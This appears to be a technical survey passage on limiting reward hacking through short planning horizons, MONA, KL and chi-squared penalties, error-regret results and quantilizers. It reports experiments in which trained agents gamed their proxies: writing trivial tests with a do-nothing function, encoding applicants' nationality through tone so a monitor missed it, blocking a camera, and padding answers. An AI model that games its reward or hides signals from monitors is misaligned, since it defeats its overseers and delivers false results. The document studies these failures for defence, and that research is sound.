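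When the model is accurate, this benefit disappears. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, studies how much value is lost by planning over a short horizon in that case. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), profit under perfect information rises with the length of the planning window and then levels off, so extending the window past that point neither raises nor lowers profit.

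### Short horizons and a wrong reward

Jiang and colleagues could choose γ by cross-validation, planning on part of the data, evaluating the policy in a model built from the rest, and keeping the γ that did best. The chosen γ performed close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. This works because errors in estimated transitions differ from one sample to the next. A misspecified reward is wrong in the same way in every sample, so cross-validation would favour the horizon whose policy gains most from the error.

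A shorter horizon can still help with a wrong reward if exploiting the error takes longer than doing the task properly. Suppose the intended plan scores 1 point after 5 steps, while a hack disables a sensor first and then scores 1 point after 10 steps and another after 15. A planner with discount factor γ prefers the hack only if γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ exceeds γ⁵, which requires γ above 0.908. But a planner with any γ below that also prefers 1 point now to a legitimate 100 points 50 steps later.

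Discounting does little when the errors are not systematically harder to reach than the intended behaviour. In random problems, Karwowski and colleagues found that true value fell less at lower γ, but the correlation was only 0.07. On their fitted line, the average fall is 0.3% of the range at γ = 0 and 1.0% at γ = 1.

### One step at a time, with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to shorten the horizon without giving up on long tasks. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to choose in each state s the action a that maximizes

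r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards do not count towards earlier actions.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the undeserved reward takes at least two steps. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan describes tampering as an investment that an agent makes now to collect high reward later. Under MONA the later reward no longer counts, so training reinforces tampering only if it earns reward immediately or looks useful to the overseer. The overseer does not have to recognize the tampering for this to work.

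Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same feedback.

**Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to one sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent got a lower training score but wrote better code, as measured by tests it never saw. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it explored.

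**Loan applications.** The same model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never caught this. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions. *MONA three month later*, an update on the project, reports that the hidden signalling appeared even without pressure from the monitor, possibly because earlier safety training had taught the model not to mention nationality.

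In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designer wanted only one box delivered, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. In the released results for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases and never to the hack. It also removed the hack from an agent that initially always used it.

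Results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents did not settle on collusion under either method.

### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that the overseer cannot recognize as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. In Go the reward is exactly right, so restricting the agent to moves that people understand would only have made it weaker. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected test outputs. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues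 advised against using it for most systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacks by other means.

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the full task. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the hack more common, but they also helped when the overseer's judgments were noisy. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. A designer would not normally know how many steps the easiest hack takes, and so would have to choose a low estimate.

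Planning over a longer horizon can lower even the proxy score. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short horizon therefore cannot guarantee safety. An agent pursuing an immediate reward may set up a hack by accident.

### How the overseer decides what to approve

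Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval for each action equals the future reward that policy would then collect. They present this as evidence that a one-step horizon need not reduce performance. But "best" means best by the environment's own reward. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the best policy may be the hack, and this approval would teach it one step at a time. The protection therefore depends on the overseer judging future consequences by something other than the proxy.

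An experiment with the loan task shows that the proxy's error can easily return. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval in place of an overseer's judgment. The agent still optimized only one step, but it learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone because the tone influenced the frozen model. They recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without observing its outcome.

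*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in that environment with simple classifiers trained to recognize intended and hacked behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. This leaves open whether learned approval would prevent hacking in an agent trained long enough to be useful.

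## Penalizing departure from a base policy

A designer can also limit how far an optimizer's behaviour moves from behaviour already known to be acceptable. People usually design or train a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind, so its worst errors are likely to lie elsewhere. For language models the usual penalty is the KL divergence from the base policy. Training then maximizes

E_π[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

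where U(y) is the proxy score of output y and β is the weight on the penalty.

### The solution under a KL penalty

As before, the best policy for this objective is

π\*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for U(y) gives β · log(π\*(y)/π_base(y)) + β · log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

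β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*.

Under this solution, a one-point lead in proxy score multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An output with base probability q therefore becomes more likely than the ordinary outputs combined once its score exceeds theirs by about β · log(1/q). At β = 0.1, that is only 1.4 points for an output with a base probability of one in a million.

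The penalty does give a guarantee if the error has a light enough tail. Let X be the proxy's error, measured from its average under the base policy. The exponential inequality behind the earlier bound on gains from preference data implies that

true gain ≥ proxy gain − β · KL − β · log E_base[exp(X/β)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy. The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the penalized proxy also maximizes this lower bound. With heavy-tailed errors the last term is infinite, which leaves room for the catastrophic failure described earlier. It can be large even for a bounded error. An error of 10 on one output in a thousand makes it about 3.1 at β = 1, so the penalized proxy would have to rise by more than 3.1 before the designer could be sure of any improvement.

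### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a different guarantee, which needs only a correlation. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above zero, across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy may be wildly wrong about anything the base policy rarely does. If we measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

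true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. The bound applies to any policy that visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

The proof takes three steps.

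1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The difference (proxy − r · true reward) then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at chi-squared divergence χ² can change the average of a quantity with variance v by at most √(v · χ²).
3. So the proxy gain minus r times the true gain is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

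This suggests maximizing the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6 at r = 0.8 and 0.31 at r = 0.95.

The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². Moving the occupancy measure half as far in the same direction halves both sides of this inequality, so staying closer to the base policy is not enough to create a guarantee, which also depends on the direction of the change.

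In some problems, no change to the base policy makes the bound positive. Suppose an assistant can do nothing about a third of the requests it receives, and its base policy chooses equally often between actions A and B for the rest. The proxy scores are −1 for a hopeless request, 1 for A and 0 for B, while the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the correlation r is 0.5. Always choosing A raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations, but the bound guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the variation in the proxy comes from differences between requests, which the policy cannot change. In one-step problems like this, the bound can be positive only if the policy's own choices account for more than 1 − r² of the proxy's variance. Here they account for a quarter, and 1 − r² is three quarters. Laidlaw and colleagues construct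 such a case for every r between 0 and 1.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng find the lowest true gain compatible with a given correlation. Writing g for the proxy gain, they obtain

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, this bound guarantees 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 1 has moved entirely in the direction the proxy favours, and no other part of the change could let a hidden error lower true value. Squaring both sides shows that the two bounds are positive under the same condition. The sharper bound therefore affects the size of the guarantee and the policy an optimizer would choose, but does not extend the guarantee to more policies.

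### Distance between actions and distance between outcomes

Both bounds use occupancy measures, whereas the usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. Small differences in action probabilities can add up, as they did for the insulin controller. Suppose an agent starts in a good room and has a 1% chance at each step of passing through a one-way door into a bad room. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time in the good room. If the chance of leaving rises to 2%, the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.004 nats per step in the good room, but the agent's share of discounted time there falls to 34%.

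The gap widens with the horizon. Suppose the base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ and the new policy with twice that. As γ approaches 1, the divergence per step shrinks towards zero, but the share of time in the good room still falls from about a half to about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar one-way door to prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement. For any r, and any such penalty and weight fixed in advance, some environment has an r-correlated proxy and a policy that raises the penalized proxy but lowers true value. In the example, the total divergence over the whole run is 0.13 nats, so a designer could partly compensate by increasing the weight in proportion to the horizon.

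The choice matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment's replies are partly random and different actions can lead to the same state. It makes no difference for single answers from a language model.

### How each penalty treats rare outputs

Chi-squared divergence penalizes shifts toward rare outputs far more heavily than KL does. In the earlier glitch example, moving all probability to the one option in 1,000 that the proxy overrates gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999. If the glitch were one in a million, the KL divergence would only double, while the chi-squared divergence would rise a thousandfold. In the original example, where r = 0.953, the move would raise the proxy by 9.5 standard deviations. The chi-squared bound subtracts 9.6 from that gain, so it correctly gives no guarantee of improvement.

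The best policy under a chi-squared penalty also has a simple form. With a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence, it is

π(y) = π_base(y) · max(0, (U(y) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. A higher score raises the probability ratio in proportion instead of exponentially. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that when rewards lie between 0 and R, adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty caps the ratio at roughly 1 + R/β. Under KL alone it can reach about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the caps are about 11 and 22,000.

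They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. Suppose the base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each with probability 0.05%. The rest of the time it gives a poor answer worth 0, so its average value is 0.25. A set of 1,000 comparisons between answers drawn from the base policy has about a 14% chance of including neither rare answer, and the reward model may then confuse the two. The table shows what happens if it does.

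| Weight β | KL: chance of the overrated answer | KL: true value | Chi-squared: chance of the overrated answer | Chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.49 |

The KL penalty can work well in this example, but its weight β is hard to choose. True value exceeds 0.45 only for β between 0.11 and 0.22 under the KL penalty, but for any β between 0.0025 and 0.31 under the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues say that no weight on the KL penalty works well here, which is too strong because β = 0.145 gives a true value of 0.47. A more elaborate construction in their appendix does rule out every KL weight.

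This protection would have reduced the gain if the reward model had been correct. In that case, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 would have given a true value of 0.98, and the chi-squared penalty only 0.50. If the reward model is equally likely to be right or wrong, both penalties average 0.50. The chi-squared penalty makes the outcome much less variable without improving the average, so its usefulness here depends on how much worse a designer considers a bad outcome than a missed gain.

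Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a training method called chi-squared preference optimization. It follows DPO but replaces log z with z + log z in the implied reward, where z is the probability ratio. This corresponds to a combined chi-squared and KL penalty. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. The method also clips extreme values.

They prove that with n comparisons and a suitable β, the regret relative to any chosen policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. In the four-answer example, C is 2 for always giving the safe answer and 2,000 for always giving the best one. The method therefore needs about a thousand times as many comparisons to guarantee the same regret relative to the best answer as to the safe one.

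The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal penalized policy, which amounts to assuming that the model's implied rewards can match the true reward. It covers errors from too little data, but not errors from a proxy that omits something the designer cares about. The bound also contains a factor that grows as exp(2R), and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose the best β from data.

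### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic, COVID and insulin settings described earlier. They also tested them on a language model trained with a small reward model, and in a grid where a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Occupancy measures have no convenient formula in such settings, so they trained a discriminator network to distinguish the states and actions of the policy being trained from those of the base policy. Its output estimates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. At each step, the training algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward.

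The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best weight for each penalty. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Insulin | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
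| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action-occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action-occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended with far lower true reward than the base policy. Penalties on action probabilities prevented that collapse, but in the COVID and insulin settings they kept true reward close to the base policy's. Penalties on the occupancy of states and actions did better than action penalties in all four settings where the two penalties differ.

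For traffic and insulin, the best penalty closed about 85% of the gap in true reward between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward, but for COVID it closed only 21%. In the tomato grid, the best penalized policies outperformed the policy trained on the true reward, which suggests that training on the true reward had not found the best policy.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL is less consistent. Chi-squared was better in all four settings when the penalty covered the occupancy of both states and actions, but KL was slightly better in three of the five when the penalty covered only action probabilities. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights. This matters because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights by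 looking at the true reward, which a designer could not do.

Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator this method uses to estimate occupancy received too few training steps. The resulting policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the bound offers no protection. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits in traffic control. Liu and colleagues also trained policies to maximize the lowest true reward compatible with r. These policies had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies, and their actual true rewards were competitive.

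They also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This improved the worst case among such rewards, but the advantage shrank when the evaluation included features missing from training. Their method still requires a value for r, which they selected by searching for the best worst-case result. The values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

### Low test error with high regret

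A designer can measure a reward model's error on held-out data, but a low error does not always make the model safe to optimize. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a low enough error ensures low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. It uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error but whose optimal policy has high regret.

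The lead author, Lukas Fluri, sets out the theorems in a summary of the paper. Test error, ε, is the average absolute difference between proxy and true reward on the data distribution, as a share of the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe if every reward model with error at most ε leads to regret below a chosen limit L. When the data give every state-action pair some probability, a sufficient condition is

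ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · p_min · L,

where p_min is the probability of the rarest pair in the data, and a return is a policy's total discounted reward. No condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2. If the best and worst policies earn the highest and lowest possible reward at every step, the condition reduces to ε < p_min · L/√2. With p_min at one in a million and L = 0.1, the error must be below 0.00000007.

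The negative result has a short proof. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L, and the states and actions it uses have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can be exactly right everywhere else and give those states and actions the highest possible score. Its test error is then below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under that model.

Fluri's example is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with every space replaced by a cat emoji, and the training data will barely cover some of them. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that use entirely separate states and actions, no data distribution is safe. With ε = 1%, 100 harmful styles would be enough if a separate policy used each one.

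Even with a fixed-weight penalty, a reward model with low error can lead to high regret. Fluri and colleagues prove this for any continuous penalty when the data give too little probability to a worst-case policy's behaviour. They prove a similar result for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the preference data come from the base policy and training uses a KL penalty. In that setting, some reward model with low error leads to high regret if every prompt has a bad response that the base policy is unlikely enough to give.

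These results and the guarantee from correlation can both hold, as a small example shows. Suppose the base policy gives a good answer, worth 1, half the time and a poor one, worth 0, almost all the rest of the time. One time in a million it gives a harmful answer worth −1, which the reward model scores at 5. All other scores are correct. The test error is three millionths of the true reward's range, and the correlation with true reward is above 0.9999.

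With a KL penalty at β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 95% of the time, and true value falls from 0.50 to −0.89, a loss of 2.8 standard deviations. The chi-squared bound still holds, because the policy's chi-squared divergence is about 900,000 and the bound at that divergence is almost exactly 2.8 standard deviations. With the chi-squared penalty at the weight the theorem recommends, the policy gives the harmful answer only 0.09% of the time, and true value is 0.998.

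The correlation guarantee therefore holds because chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes concentrating on very rare outputs. But the recommended weight depends on the correlation r, which the designer has to estimate. A sample of 10,000 answers would miss the harmful one 99% of the time. When it is missing, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, the recommended weight would be zero, and the optimizer would always give the harmful answer. The designer must also measure the correlation on the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error on that behaviour is at most a share ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. A low error on other data does not guarantee this bound.

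Lukas Fluri stresses that these are worst-case results. They do not show how often ordinary training would produce a reward model with such an error.

### Favouring flat optima

A policy can also stay near regions where the proxy is accurate without staying close to the base policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize the squared length of the policy gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy reward changes as the model's parameters change. The penalty favours flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. They estimate its effect with little computation by shifting the parameters slightly along the gradient, computing the gradient again and using the difference between the two gradients.

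Their argument is that similar outputs should have similar true rewards. If a policy often produces pairs of similar outputs with very different proxy scores, the proxy must be wrong about many of them. Suppose "similar" means within a distance δ, the true reward changes by at most Lδ over that distance, and a pair counts as too sharp when its proxy scores differ by more than K. If such pairs occur with probability P, the proxy's error in predicting preferences, measured by its training loss, exceeds that of the true reward by at least

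2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where σ is the sigmoid function and K is greater than Lδ. They also prove that a flat optimum limits P, assuming continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a smooth proxy. Language models do not meet these assumptions, so the case for using the method on them rests on experiments.

The table shows results with the strength of each penalty tuned separately. For the instruction-following tasks, GPT-4.1 Nano compared the model's answers with reference answers. For the arithmetic word problems, a small language model graded the answers during training, and the table reports actual accuracy.

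| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Arithmetic, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Arithmetic, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

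Without a penalty, models learned to raise the grader's scores with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy collapsed. The gradient's length increased as this hacking began. The instruction results are weaker evidence about what people want, because GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences used for training. The method added little computation: in one experiment, about 0.09 seconds per update, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the samples. It may also appeal to developers who have dropped the KL penalty when training on checkable tasks.

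Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy moves to the current policy at regular intervals. By the formula for π\*, a stage that reached its optimum would multiply the reference probabilities by exp(U/β), so i such stages would give the same policy as a single penalty of weight β/i. In practice, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter summarizer's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed weight matched them on the gold score, so the result depended on the path of training as well as the objective. Resets substantially improved two of the three other models tested but did not improve the third. As the gradient shrank late in each stage, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own outputs.

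Although a large gradient can reveal a sharp error in the proxy, the proxy can still be wrong where the gradient is small. In the earlier glitch example, every glitch scores exactly 10, so a policy that produces only glitches is at a flat optimum. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour such an optimum and even cause reward hacking, although they did not see this in their experiments.

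## Limiting selection among sampled options

A designer can also keep an optimizer close to a base policy by letting it return only options that the base policy produces and limiting how selectively it chooses among them. This requires no penalty during training. The simplest versions have a guarantee that holds no matter how much the proxy overrates rare options.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such rule, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A q-quantilizer ranks options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of a base distribution, and draws at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring option that the base distribution can produce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggested in its summary *New paper* (2015) that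 the base distribution could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and assume for now that c(a) is never negative. If D(a) is the option's base probability, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Therefore

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

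At q = 0.01, the expected hidden harm is at most 100 times the base distribution's. Suppose a human trader's decisions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a market crash, and the proxy counts only profit. A 0.01-quantilizer built on those decisions has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, even if crashing the market is the most profitable option.

If the cut-off does not split an option, the quantilizer makes every option it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. Limiting KL divergence alone protects much less, because a policy within 4.6 nats of the trader's behaviour could crash the market 38% of the time.

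Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when the designer knows only the hidden cost's average, k, under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the argument. Suppose a rule chooses one option t times as often as the base distribution does, and no option more than t times as often. In the worst case, that option carries the entire hidden cost and the rule's expected cost is t · k, which depends only on t because k is fixed. Among all rules with t no greater than 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the top-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows. A rule that sometimes picks an option outside the base distribution has no guaranteed limit on its expected cost.

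The designer still has to choose q. The guaranteed true value is the average proxy score of the options kept, minus k/q. If proxy scores are standard normal and k is 0.01, the guarantee is −0.01 at q = 1, 1.65 at q = 0.1 and −6.6 at q = 0.001. It peaks at 1.94 near q = 0.026. Finding that peak requires estimating k, which rare disasters make difficult.

### Conditions that weaken the guarantee

A bound of 100 times the base distribution's hidden cost guarantees little if that cost is already high, as it is when people often make the mistake that the proxy rewards. Suppose one answer in ten is padded, each padded answer has a hidden cost of 1, and the proxy prefers padded answers to all others. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer returns only padded answers, so its expected hidden cost is 1, exactly the bound of 10 times 0.1. Staying among ordinary options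 does not help here because the proxy is wrong about those options.

Repeated decisions can compound the factor of 1/q. If the harms from separate decisions add up, the total stays within 1/q times the base distribution's total. But some harms require a particular sequence of actions. Over ten decisions with q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make such a sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 10 but allows much less selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that harms are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

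The guarantee also depends on the proxy never underrating an option. Carey considers the case where options can be better than their scores by up to b. Suppose 99% of options are better than their scores by 1 and the remaining 1% are worse by 99. If the 1% have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer incurs a hidden cost of 99, even though the average hidden cost under the base distribution is zero. In general, the expected hidden cost can reach k/q + (1 − q)b/q.

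If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but no option can lose more than some fixed amount, a quantilizer might discard every option with a hidden benefit and keep only options with the maximum loss. Full optimization would have the same maximum loss and a higher proxy score. Carey proves that either full optimization or imitation gives the best guarantee in this case, depending on the numbers.

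### Tests on corrupted rewards and simulated games

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply quantilization to an agent whose reward signal is false in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

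Let f be the share of states with false rewards, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a share δ of states has a true reward below δ, so at least a share 1 − δ passes the threshold. The agent then picks a false state with probability at most f/(1 − δ), and its expected true reward per step is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold, δ = 1 − √f, guarantees a value of (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are false (f = 0.001), the guaranteed value is 0.94, so regret is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize expected reward can have a regret close to 1. The guarantee depends on the assumption that good states are plentiful, which requires at least half of all states to be worth 0.5 or more.

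Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and most others 0.1. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, explored at random 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning chose actions at random, favoring higher-scoring ones.

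| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds admit the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and exclude the rest, so the rule as defined would earn about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 at any of them. The results with two and four goals are close to these values. The low results with one goal probably come from the implementation. Individual runs also varied widely, because each tended to settle on one tile.

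An agent's chance of avoiding a bad outcome can depend on whether it randomizes over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that samples among high-scoring actions will nearly always reach the corrupt state, while one that samples among high-scoring states has an even chance of avoiding it.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In Mountain Car (901 recordings), a car must get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy measures only how far right it is. In Hopper (3,835 recordings), a one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the proxy measures how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball (380 recordings), the proxy is the game score, and the designer does not want the player to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey kept the recordings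 with the highest proxy scores and trained networks to imitate them. He did this for several values of q down to 0.01, with five runs for each value.

In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the proxy achieved a high proxy score but low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat the baseline of imitating all the recordings, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too favourable.

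The pattern does not match the theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the proxy never underrates a game. But stricter selection did not clearly raise even the proxy score in Video Pinball, and the top 1% of 380 games is only about four recordings, so the trained networks may not have reproduced the play they were meant to imitate.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n on the same options

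Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A method that draws n options from the base distribution and returns one of them can return a given option only if it was drawn, so it returns that option at most n times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution.

Suppose a language model drafts replies to customers who want a refund, and the proxy is accurate except that it rewards promises of money the company does not owe.

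| Reply | Base probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Adequate | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Good | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Excellent | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| False promise | 1% | 5 | −10 |

The next table compares the two rules at equal values of n and 1/q.

| n or 1/q | Quantilizer: chance of false promise | Quantilizer: true value | Best-of-n: chance of false promise | Best-of-n: true value |
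|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.61 | 1% | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.22 | 2% | 1.93 |
| 5 | 5% | 2.55 | 5% | 2.18 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.20 | 18% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 100% | −10.00 | 63% | −4.88 |

At n = 5, the two rules return false promises about equally often, but the quantilizer's other replies are all good or excellent. Best-of-5 returns a curt or adequate reply 33% of the time, when its five draws include nothing better. At n = 100, the quantilizer returns only false promises, so its hidden cost is exactly 100 times the base distribution's. Best-of-100 returns an honest reply whenever it draws no false promise.

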